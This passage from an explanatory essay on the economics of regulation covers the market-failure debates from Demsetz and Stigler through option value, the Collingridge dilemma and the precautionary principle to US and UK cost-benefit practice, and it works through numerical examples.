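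Harold Demsetz directed the same suspicion at Arrow in a 1969 article. He accused much of policy economics of a "nirvana approach", in which economists compare an actual market with an ideal and call the difference inefficiency. He wanted them to compare the market with the government that would really replace it. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, sets out the three fallacies he found in Arrow's paper.

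Demsetz called one fallacy "the grass is always greener". Arrow had shown that markets underinvest in research and inferred that government should pay for it, but nobody can tell from studying the market alone whether government would do better. Demsetz thought politicians were often more afraid of risk than businesses were. Politicians held back improvements to the postal service, for example, because they would lose votes over the layoffs.

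The "free lunch" fallacy is to treat a cost as a defect. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up costs more than it is worth, and nobody calls that inefficient. Demsetz applied the same reasoning to risks that nobody insures. He thought that complaining about insured people becoming careless commits the third fallacy, that "people could be different".

The first objection is the strongest, though Arrow had been more careful than it implies. He wrote in his summary that markets underinvest "as compared with an ideal", and he raised several doubts about government funding in his closing pages. The free-lunch objection leads to conclusions that are too strong if economists apply it without limit. The Fraser Institute's account, for example, calls the absence of many markets for risk "a market success", on the grounds that markets eliminate whatever costs more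 than it is worth. But the absence of a market shows only that private parties did not find it profitable to create one. Government may be able to cover these risks more cheaply because it can compel everybody to take part, and Demsetz's own method requires somebody to check whether it can.

Demsetz's own *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, published two years before his attack on Arrow, "exemplifies perfectly" the nirvana approach he later criticized, according to *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013).

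### Stigler on who acquires regulation

Stigler doubted that regulation was even an attempt to correct market failure. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which operates mainly for that industry's benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

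An industry can ask the state for subsidies, barriers against new firms, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler thought barriers were usually worth more to an industry than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate licences while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

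Consumers tolerate this because each loses little. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, roughly $25 for each American. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25, but an oil company will spend a great deal to keep its share of the gain. Stigler also drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that small groups organise more easily than large ones (ProMarket, 2021).

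Stigler's statistical evidence was more mixed than his conclusion suggested. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and he expected the limits to be strictest where trucks threatened the railways most. He compared the states by the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a rail journey and the quality of the roads. Together these explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But he included road quality because the public would worry about damage to its highways, so the test did not rule out the public interest as an influence on the limits. He also tried to explain the timing of state licensing for eleven occupations, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust".

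Stigler is more convincing about airlines and trucking than about regulation in general. Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, accepts that some rules do more good than harm but finds that they may still weaken competition. The Conversable Economist (2022) gives his example of drug testing, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators can. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) also rejects the conclusion that regulatory cures are always worse than the disease.

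### Wolf's list and the comparative test

In 1979 Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, published a list of government failures to match Bator's list of market failures. He called them "nonmarket failures". Public agencies have no profit figure to reveal waste, so their costs can rise unnoticed. They develop goals of their own, such as a larger budget or more advanced equipment. Their actions have unplanned side effects, and they distribute power and favours unfairly. Wolf concluded that market failure is necessary but not sufficient to justify public intervention.

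Under the test that emerged from these arguments, government should intervene only if the expected loss from leaving the market alone exceeds the expected loss from intervening. The loss from intervening must include the cost of complying with the rule and enforcing it, the rule's side effects, and any harm it fails to prevent.

Suppose a workshop's fumes do 5 of harm a year to its neighbours and a filter would stop them for 4. This is a real externality, and fitting the filter would leave a gain of 1. But a rule requiring filters also costs 2 in inspections and 1 in record-keeping:

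Loss without the rule: 5
Loss with the rule: 4 + 2 + 1 = 7

The test implies that government should leave the fumes alone, even though the neighbours go on suffering without compensation. It adds up losses regardless of who bears them, so a person who thinks the neighbours have a right to clean air can reasonably reject its conclusion.

The answer also depends on what else the government could do. If a tax on fumes would lead the workshop to fit the filter at a total cost of 4.5, including collection, the tax passes the test that the rule failed. The test also has to use expected losses. If there is a 10% chance that the fumes do 50 of harm rather than 5, the expected harm is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5, and even the clumsy rule, which costs 7, is worth having.

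### How much of the criticism holds

Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz gave the best answer to Demsetz in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986). They proved that when information is imperfect or some markets for risk are missing, competition generally does not produce an efficient result, even by a standard that takes those limits as given. For example, people with fire insurance take too little care, and the insurer cannot watch them. Demsetz would count this as a cost like any other, but a small subsidy for fire extinguishers can reduce fires enough to lower everyone's premium by more than the tax that pays for it, without anyone watching the policyholders.

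This result refutes the claim that market failures exist only in comparison with nirvana. It also complicates the usual rule that harm through prices is not an externality, because in such markets a change in prices can itself reduce efficiency. But the proof shows only that a helpful tax or subsidy exists. Officials must still find it and want to enact it, so Stigler's and Wolf's doubts still apply.

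Zerbe and McCurdy's main complaint is that market failures are so common that finding one is a weak argument for intervention. A neighbour who plants too few flowers causes an externality, and so does a motorist who drives too slowly. Zerbe and McCurdy argue that market failure is neither sufficient nor necessary for intervention. To show that it is insufficient, they imagine pollution that does $125,000 of damage and would cost $100,000 to stop, plus $26,000 in government paperwork, so intervening would cost $1,000 more than the damage. This argument is sound, and it applies the same comparative test.

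Their argument that government action can be justified without a market failure is weaker. They point out that a cheaper way of collecting taxes is worth adopting whether or not it removes an externality. This is true, but it concerns the government's own efficiency and gives no reason to restrict a private firm whose market works well.

Historical cases show the risk of inferring a market failure from theory alone. The economist James Meade argued in 1952 that apple growers and beekeepers needed taxes and subsidies, because each benefits the other without being paid. Steven Cheung later found that growers in Washington State routinely hired bees under contract and could find beekeepers in the telephone directory. Lighthouses are a less clear example. By 1820 private individuals ran 22 of the lighthouses in England and Wales, and the official body, Trinity House, ran 24, but the private owners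 relied on a Crown patent to collect tolls.

Gerald Faulhaber, an economist who defended the concept of market failure, said that it is everywhere, like friction, and that engineers manage friction by asking how serious it is. The comparison seems right, and it implies that Bator's list is useful for finding problems but not very useful for deciding what to do about them.

### The burden of proof and the date

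Economists in Pigou's tradition could propose a remedy as soon as they had identified a market failure. After Coase and Demsetz, anyone proposing a rule also had to show that it would work better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. But Marciano and Medema report that the older view, in which market failures call for state correction, remained dominant throughout the twentieth century. However, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in American policy during the 1970s towards limiting government action to "evident and measurable market failures".

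The comparative test does not require a failure to be evident, and it has no built-in preference for markets, since a defender of the market could equally be asked to show that leaving it alone costs less. The preference came from a belief, which Coase held openly, that regulation usually disappoints. Evidence can overturn that belief for an old industry, but a new technology has no record of how either the market or a regulator has performed, so whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. Coase's advice to study how institutions work in practice can then become advice to wait, even though he was writing about which institution to choose.

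People often cite regulatory capture as a reason for delay, because a regulator with fewer powers has less for firms to acquire. But delay also affects which firms acquire those powers. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into campaigning for legislation, and he thought the smallest industries were effectively shut out of politics. A government that waits until a few firms dominate a technology may therefore end up writing its rules with the firms best able to influence them.

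Acting early carries a similar danger. In 1930, when trucks carried only about 4% of freight between cities, the railways were already using state regulation against them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A rule may favour the industry that a new technology threatens if it is made early, and the new industry if it is made late. The same rule can pass the comparative test in one year and fail it in another, and neither Coase nor Stigler offered a way to decide when to act.

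## Theories of when to act under uncertainty, 1974 to 2009

Environmental economists gave the first formal answer to the question that Coase and Stigler had left open. They studied proposals to build on forests and valleys. A government that allows building cannot get the forest back, but if it waits, it can still allow it later. When to build was therefore a separate question from whether the building was worth having. The same reasoning can favour regulating early or late, depending on whether the harm or the rule is harder to undo.

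### Irreversible harm and option value

Two papers separately reached the central result in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, complained that economists treated uncertain environmental damage as if they knew its size. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. Planners usually replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages and chose the option with the larger average. Henry proved that this method leads planners to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

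Suppose a road will be worth 10 to the next generation, and the forest it would destroy will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability. The forest is worth 9 on average, so a planner who works with averages builds the road now. A planner who waits to learn what the forest is worth will build only if the answer is 0, which gives an average of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14

Building now locks in 10, which is 4 less than the value of waiting. That difference is the option value, and the planner should wait unless the benefits lost by going without the road in the meantime are greater than 4.

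Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, which for this example is:

Option value = E[max(road, forest)] − max(E[road], E[forest])

E stands for the expected value. The result is never negative, because a planner who sees the values before choosing can do at least as well as one who doesn't. But if the planner learns nothing by waiting, the result is zero and waiting has no option value. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

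### Rules can be irreversible too

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs 100 and will earn either 160 or 60, with equal probability. The average is 110, so a firm using the standard test would build it, for an expected gain of 10. A firm that first waits to see how the market develops will build only in the good case, and its expected gain is 0.5 × 60 = 30, less whatever it loses by starting late.

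Fisher shows that the two theories are formally equivalent, since the firm gains only if it can both postpone and learn something in the meantime. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, adds that the two theories measure slightly different things. Arrow and Fisher's option value is the value of learning if the forest is preserved, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving it.

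Complying with a rule is also an investment. A power company that fits scrubbers to its chimneys cannot recover the money if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through the example of a policy that ends all emissions of a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability.

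Under the standard test, the government should adopt the policy now because it is worth $0.5 billion more than it costs. But acting now gives up the chance to save the money if the damage turns out to be low. Pindyck puts the expected saving from delay at $1.330 billion and the expected extra damage at $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million. This assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, the extra damage from delay rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act at once.

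Pindyck then makes the future damage more uncertain without changing its average, by setting it at either $0 or $40. With the original 2% decay, waiting is now better by $506 million. The added uncertainty strengthens the case for delay because a government that had acted would regret it more if the pollutant proved harmless.

Uncertainty can also favor stricter policy now. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) gives the example of a long-lived air pollutant and a quota that the government can easily relax. The government can then respond easily to good news but not to bad news, so greater uncertainty calls for a tighter quota today. Saying that we know too little about a technology therefore does not justify either regulating it or leaving it alone, unless we also say which mistake would be harder to correct.

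Economists have tried to measure the two effects mainly for climate change, and their models give different results. Pindyck reports that in one of Charles Kolstad's models only the sunk cost of cutting emissions mattered, because warming builds up so slowly that society could always cut emissions a little more in later years. This result favours delay, but it depends on the slow build-up and would not apply to a harm that spreads in months.

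Politics can also make a rule hard to undo. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, counts both political inflexibility and sunk costs as obstacles to reversing a policy, and notes that together they often matter more than the permanence of environmental damage. Friedman's railway commission, which outlived the monopoly it was meant to control, is an example of political inflexibility. Legislators can reduce this inflexibility by giving a rule an expiry date, but they cannot recover what firms have already spent on complying.

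### A two-period example

A small example can include both kinds of irreversibility. Suppose a new technology has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, in which case it does 30 units of harm in each of two periods. A rule costs 10 units whenever the government adopts it, and it stops all later harm. Everyone learns whether the technology is harmful at the end of the first period.

If the government never acts, the expected harm is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The rule costs only 10, so it passes the comparative test that came out of the arguments of Coase and Demsetz. But the government can also wait and adopt the rule only if the technology proves harmful:

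Cost of waiting = 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 8

Waiting is therefore the cheapest policy, even though the rule is worth having. The government accepts an expected harm of 6 in return for an 80% chance of never having to pay for the rule.

Now suppose there is a chance *r* that by the second period nobody can stop the harm. A harmful technology then costs 30 in the second period with probability *r*, and otherwise costs 10 for the rule:

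Cost of waiting = 6 + 0.2 × [10(1 − *r*) + 30*r*] = 8 + 4*r*

Acting now still costs 10, so it is better than waiting once *r* is above one half. If harm in the second period triples to 90, perhaps because many more people use the technology by then, waiting costs 8 + 16*r* and the threshold falls to one eighth. A government that is 80% confident it can step in later should therefore wait in the first case and act in the second. If the technology keeps spreading while a legislature debates, the time needed to pass a law also raises *r*.

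The case for waiting also depends on the government learning more about the harm in the first period. Suppose the harm can still be stopped, but the first period reveals nothing. The government then faces the same odds with one period left, and the rule costs 10 to prevent an expected harm of 6. It will not adopt the rule, so its total expected cost is 12, which is more than if it had acted immediately.

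The case for acting now is stronger when a rule is easy to undo. Suppose the rule costs 10 and repealing it would recover 5. With an 80% chance that the technology proves harmless and the government repeals the rule, acting now has an expected cost of 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6, compared with 8 for waiting. Acting now is better whenever repeal recovers more than 2.5.

This last result assumes that people learn the truth even while the rule is in force. They may if knowledge comes from laboratory research (learning by waiting). If it comes only from using the technology (learning by doing), a ban also stops the learning. If the technology is harmless, nobody finds out, so the government never repeals the rule and acting now costs the full 10. Pindyck mentions a climate model by Kelly and Kolstad in which learning by doing can justify higher emissions today, because people learn more about the effects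 of greenhouse gases when their concentration is higher. Recent economic models of AI rest on similar assumptions about learning from use.

Hayek's case for discovery is strongest when people learn only by doing. Even then, the government may be able to allow a limited trial instead of a ban or unrestricted sale. If a trial with a tenth of the users would reveal as much as full adoption, it would expose far fewer people to the harm.

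### Collingridge and technologies that can be corrected

In the example, *r* is fixed, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that it tends to rise as knowledge improves. Early on, a society can change a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

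Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Later everyone could see the damage, but by then other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

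Widespread use of a technology often reveals its harms and also makes them hard to remove. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many effects become evident only once people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and built it into social and economic life. A government that waits for that evidence may by then be unable to do much about the harm.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, although people often cite it as if it were his conclusion. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) note that he thought it could be overcome, and their paper, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, presents the EU's AI Act as a response to it. He doubted that better forecasting would help, and he advised societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct. He called a decision highly "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake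 quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small and can be repaired quickly and cheaply too.

To achieve this, Collingridge suggested that a society keep alternatives available so that it does not depend on one technology, or choose systems that still perform tolerably when something goes wrong. Genus and Stirling add that many small units leave more options open than a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. A society has to take these steps before anyone has found a harm, so Collingridge's approach differs from wait-and-see, although both rely on learning from mistakes.

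In the two-period example, corrigibility means a lower *r*. Suppose *r* is 0.75, so waiting costs 11, while acting now costs 10. If developers could spend 1 on a design that guaranteed the harm could still be stopped, waiting would cost 8 + 1 = 9. That would be better than banning the technology or waiting without the design.

Croy objects that no developer can calculate how much corrigibility to pay for without the predictions Collingridge said were impossible. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money spent on corrigibility is wasted. It can also be reasonable to accept less flexibility when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

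This objection seems right, but it is less serious than it first appears. Croy also points out that complete ignorance is unusual. People could foresee the consequences of electric cars in 1990 much better than those of petrol cars in 1908. Rough estimates may be enough to show that a cheap safeguard is worth buying, though they will rarely show exactly how much to spend. When people know very little, Croy recommends developing several alternatives and making sure that some are corrigible.

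### When liability is enough

As in the earlier externality example, the prospect of paying damages can stop a harmful sale without a new rule, so waiting through the first period may do much less harm than in the two-period example. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine whether to rely on lawsuits for damages or on rules that apply before harm occurs.

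One factor is who knows more about the risks. Liability leaves decisions to the firm, which works well if the firm understands its own risks best. Regulation works better if a public authority knows more, perhaps because the authority has paid for research that no single firm would fund.

Liability also fails when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing 100 in harm, and a safety measure that costs 5 would remove the risk. The measure saves society an expected 10, so the firm should adopt it. But a firm with assets of only 20 can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is 2 and it will not spend 5 on the measure. Shavell (2005) calls such parties "judgment-proof" and shows that they take too little care and engage in the harmful activity too often.

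The third consideration is whether victims will sue. They may not know what injured them, or the harm may appear only after many years. Even a rich firm in the example would not buy the safety measure if it expected a successful claim only 40% of the time, because its expected payment would then be 4.

Finally, courts and regulators both cost money to run. Courts act only when somebody has been hurt, while inspectors have to visit safe firms as well as dangerous ones. Regulation therefore costs less only where checking firms in advance is cheap or litigation is unusually expensive.

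Knowledge and administrative costs often favour liability, while firms' inability to pay damages and their chance of escaping a lawsuit favour regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also allows for regulators who know too little to set the right standard for each firm, and finds that using both instruments together is often best. For new technologies, this implies that liability makes waiting safer when harms are moderate and traceable, but much less so when a disaster would cost more than any developer owns. Governments can require firms to hold enough assets or insurance, but they must do so before the disaster.

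### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and diplomats addressed timing more directly. The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A group of scientists and activists went further in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatened health or the environment and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to carry out the activity.

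The Rio version rejects only the argument that government must wait because the science is uncertain. It still allows government to wait for a better reason. In the original two-period example, the reason is that government will soon learn the truth and will still be able to stop the harm.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the stronger version of the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it is paralysing because both action and inaction carry risks. A regulator who holds back a new medicine until it is proven safe protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the medicine and delaying it. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give guidance only because people notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones,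 and overlook others.

This is a convincing criticism of the Wingspread version, but it has less force against a principle that compares how reversible the two mistakes are. In the two-period example, both options carry a risk, yet one still leads to smaller losses than the other. Sunstein accepted part of this point and later defended a narrower principle for catastrophic harms, under which societies should pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes and keep their options open.

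Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked in 2000 whether economics could justify the precautionary principle. In their model, people consume something that may do damage later, and science will improve in the meantime. The prospect of better science can be a reason to consume less until it arrives, but it also gives people a reason to consume more today, because they will be able to adjust in time and the danger becomes easier to live with. Whether it favours caution depends, as Pindyck notes, on the shape of the utility function, which describes how people's well-being changes with what they consume.

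For one standard family of utility functions, the three economists found that the prospect of better science justifies more caution today if a measure called relative risk aversion is below one, and less caution if it is above one. Many economists put the figure above one. The prospect of learning more is therefore not automatically a reason to be careful now, though an irreversible danger can still justify precaution.

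### Catastrophic tails

All these calculations assume that the expected harm is a definite number. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, questioned this in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. He was worried about "fat tails", meaning probabilities that fall only slowly as outcomes get worse.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a harm of 10, which contributes 1 to the expected harm. If each doubling of the harm cuts its probability to a quarter, the next contributions are 0.5 and 0.25, and the total approaches 2. If each doubling only halves the probability, every step adds another 1, so the total grows without limit and depends mostly on the worst cases, however unlikely they are.

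Weitzman argued that limited data leave us with a fat tail of this kind, because we cannot rule out extreme outcomes that we have never observed. He also assumed that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these imply his "dismal theorem", that society should give up almost anything today for a little protection against catastrophe. He took the theorem to show that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on how the analyst cuts off the tail, and did not mean the infinite answer literally. His list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems".

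William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. People don't act as if avoiding a tiny chance of ruin were worth any sacrifice, and if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the answer is no longer infinite. Pindyck argued in 2011 that with such a limit, a thin tail can justify as much action as a fat one. Sunstein's objection also applies, because if a technology might prevent one catastrophe and cause another, there may be a fat tail on both sides.

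The critics are right that a government cannot use the theorem to decide how much to spend. Weitzman's more modest point still holds, since an analysis that omits the worst cases may omit most of the expected harm. But a possible catastrophe justifies a rule only if the rule makes the catastrophe less likely. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which the rate of catastrophe does not depend on how much people pollute. In that case, the risk makes it best to pollute more, because there is less of a future to protect. If pollution makes the catastrophe sufficiently more likely, the best policy is to pollute less.

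In later work on climate change, Pindyck describes early action as partly insurance against catastrophe, but he still finds the net effect of the two kinds of irreversibility ambiguous.

The risk of catastrophe also weakens the main argument for waiting, which is that it brings information. Suppose officials think it equally likely that a technology is safe or that it carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. A dangerous technology would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, so ten years without one should lower their estimate that it is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%. Officials may learn much more from smaller accidents and laboratory tests, but Arrow's work on invention suggests that markets will fund too little of that testing.

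## The market-failure test becomes government practice, 1978 to 2000

American officials used the comparative test first to remove old regulations and then to screen new ones, but they did not settle when a government should act.

### Deregulation under both parties

Stigler had criticised the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where airlines could fly and what they could charge. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, held hearings on the Board. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the Board did not regulate, charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines for similar distances. Congress deregulated routes and fares in October 1978, with strong support from Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Jimmy Carter had appointed to run the Board. The Board closed at the end of 1984.

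Carter also signed laws in 1980 that loosened controls on trucking and railways. Ronald Reagan's administration then loosened controls on buses. In 1995 a Republican Congress and Bill Clinton agreed to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Friedman had cited as a regulator that had outlived its purpose.

The reformers had good evidence of government failure. They had forty years of the Board's decisions to examine, and they could compare the airlines it regulated with unregulated ones flying the same kinds of aircraft. Nobody has evidence like this for a new technology. The reforms also dealt mainly with prices and entry. The Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft and pilots before they flew, and the federal agencies set up around 1970 to control pollution and workplace hazards kept their powers. Presidents of both parties tried to discipline those agencies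 by making them justify each new rule.

### Reagan's order and Clinton's

Gerald Ford and Carter had already asked agencies to analyse the economic effects of important rules. Under that system, White House aides had to prove that a proposed rule was not cost-effective, according to a 1981 article on the Cato Institute's website. Reagan moved the burden to the agencies in February 1981 with Executive Order 12291. Unless a statute ruled out this test, an agency could act only if "the potential benefits to society" outweighed the potential costs, according to the Reagan Library's copy of the order. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit in the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), checked the agencies' work.

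The word "potential" allowed agencies to count harm that had not happened yet. But the 1981 article criticized the order for not explaining how to demonstrate benefits that nobody could quantify. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 12291* lists this among the later criticisms, along with OIRA's ability to delay a rule indefinitely.

Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 but kept much of it. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, considers his version much closer to Reagan's than to Ford's or Carter's. Under the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), the benefits of a rule have to "justify" its costs, and agencies may consider fairness and effects that are hard to quantify. Clinton also put market failure into the text, where the compelling needs that can justify a rule include the failure of private markets "to protect or improve the health and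 safety of the public".

This is a looser idea of market failure than Bator's. A motorcycle market might be perfectly efficient, with riders who understand and accept the risks, and still do little to protect their health. The order also requires agencies to use the best information they can reasonably obtain, which may include laboratory results as well as records of deaths and injuries.

The order governs agencies and does not limit Congress's reasons for legislating. A legislator who cites it against a bill is therefore appealing to a principle of good practice, not a legal requirement. Clinton also left independent commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission, out of OIRA's review of individual rules.

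By the end of the 1990s, cost-benefit analysis had support in both parties. *Shining a Bright Light on Regulators*, from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, described a bipartisan agreement on its usefulness that had taken many years to build. *Regulatory Accounting*, a 1999 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that both the executive and Congress had required such analysis of certain rules for nearly 20 years.

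### Circular A-4 and the Green Book

OMB issues guidelines on how agencies should apply the orders. The Clinton-era guidelines required an agency to explain which market failure it proposed to remedy, and why the remedy should be federal, before it compared costs and benefits. George W. Bush's OMB replaced them in 2003 with Circular A-4. The EPA notes that the circular covers three kinds of market failure: externalities, market power, and inadequate or unequal information. Agencies may also justify a rule on other grounds under the circular, such as privacy or fairness. A writer for the Cato Institute complained in 2003 that the draft circular imposed less discipline on agencies than Clinton's guidelines had.

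The Competitive Enterprise Institute objected to the test itself. Its president, Fred Smith, wrote in its comments, CEI (2003), that OMB had started "a massive search for 'imperfections'" by comparing real markets with a utopian one. Smith was repeating Demsetz's complaint about the nirvana approach, this time against a Republican administration. He even blamed the test for making OIRA take the precautionary principle seriously. Not everyone who wanted less regulation, then, saw the market-failure test as a policy of waiting.

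In 2007 Bush amended Clinton's order to require agencies to identify in writing the specific market failure, or other specific problem, that a rule would address. Critics said this made market failure the criterion for regulating. The administration replied that other kinds of problem could still justify a rule. Barack Obama revoked the amendment in 2009, and his OMB stated in published questions and answers about Circular A-4 that a rule could be justified by something other than a market failure.

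OMB revised the circular in November 2023. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) describes how the revision added systematic errors in people's own decisions to the possible reasons for regulating. Cordes, who had reviewed the draft for OMB, thought these errors deserved consideration but warned that regulators might make them too. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered OMB to reinstate the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025), and OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

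The British equivalent is the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending and regulation. The current edition, *The Green Book (2026)*, adds co-ordination failure to the usual four market failures. This occurs when households and businesses would all gain from acting together but cannot arrange it. The guide describes market failure and equity as reasons economists often give for intervention, and ministers' priorities are also expected to shape the case for acting. Officials must still explain why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the result themselves.

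The Green Book also requires officials to compare every proposal with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. The guide warns that this "does not mean doing nothing", because people will go on adapting and the existing arrangements have costs and risks of their own. Officials are therefore comparing two forecasts, and those who wait for harm before acting have chosen business as usual.

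### An agency goes through the steps

Suppose engineers at an American agency estimate a 30% chance that a new home battery has a flaw that causes fires. If it does, the fires will do $100 million of damage a year, mostly to neighbours. None of these batteries has caught fire yet.

The agency first identifies the market failure. Damage to neighbours is an externality, and there is also unequal information because buyers cannot see the flaw. The Mercatus Center, a pro-market research centre at George Mason University, wants an agency to have evidence of "a significant, systemic market failure or other problem" at this stage. The agency's evidence here is laboratory tests and the manufacturers' weak incentive to protect strangers.

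The agency must then explain why nobody else will solve the problem. Insurers that know about the flaw might charge more to cover homes with the battery. Victims could sue, but a fire can destroy the evidence of its cause, and a small importer may be unable to pay damages. States could change their building codes, but complying with fifty different codes may be expensive for companies that sell nationally.

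Next it compares the options. Expected damage without a rule is 0.3 × 100 = 30, in millions of dollars a year.

| Option | Share of fires prevented | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning label | 20% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Design standard | 90% | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Ban | 100% | 30 | 150 | −120 |

The design standard is the best option, and the agency can justify it before any house fire occurs. Circular A-4 sets a particularly demanding burden of proof for other remedies such as price controls, quotas and controls on who may enter a trade, except for entry controls that are indispensable to health and safety. A licence to make batteries would need to fit that exception.

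The circular also suggests that an agency without enough data should consider deferring its decision, and weigh the value of better information against the costs of delay. If tests would reveal the truth within a year and the agency could then repeal the standard at no cost, deferral would lose that year's net benefit of 7. If manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to meet the standard, the option value of waiting could exceed that loss. American guidance has therefore included the economists' theory of timing, as a suggestion, since 2003.

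### Why the demand for numbers still favours waiting

In practice the 30% is the hardest number in the table to defend. Manufacturers can tell the agency what the new design costs, but the chance of a flaw is a matter of judgement, and OIRA may reject it as speculative. If the agency then describes the danger only in words, its table shows a cost of 20 and no quantified benefit. After a year of fires had shown everyone that the battery was flawed, the benefit would be 90 and the same standard would pass easily.

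The agency can avoid this by asking how likely the flaw would have to be for the standard to be worth having. The 2003 circular recommends this approach, and the Green Book calls the threshold a switching value. The standard beats doing nothing if the probability is above about 22%, and beats the label if it is above about 26%. An official may be able to defend an estimate of "more than 26%" without being able to defend exactly 30%.

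The costs that Hayek cared about are just as hard to count. No table includes the better battery that a firm would have invented without the standard. Omitting lost inventions makes a rule look better than it is, but because the agency carries the burden of proof, omitting the main benefit usually stops the rule. Also, the agency has to write an analysis only when it proposes a rule. Clinton's order tells it to consider not regulating, but if it never starts on a rule, nobody requires it to show that inaction was worth the risk.

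Discounting also makes it harder to justify rules that prevent distant harms. Economists treat a dollar of benefit later as worth less than a dollar now. Suppose a rule costs $20 today and prevents $100 of harm in thirty years. At 7% a year, which Cordes says was the default rate in the 2003 circular, that benefit is worth $13 today and the rule fails a cost-benefit test. At the 1.7% that OMB proposed in its 2023 draft, it is worth $60 and the rule passes. Cordes thought 1.7% was falsely precise and suggested about 3%, which would make the benefit worth $41.

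Cost-benefit analysis can also support regulation. In 1985 Reagan's EPA used it to justify cutting the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90%. But by then scientists had measured lead in the blood of thousands of people. The method worked well for a harm that had been visible in the data for years, which is consistent with the worry about relying on it for harms that are not yet visible.

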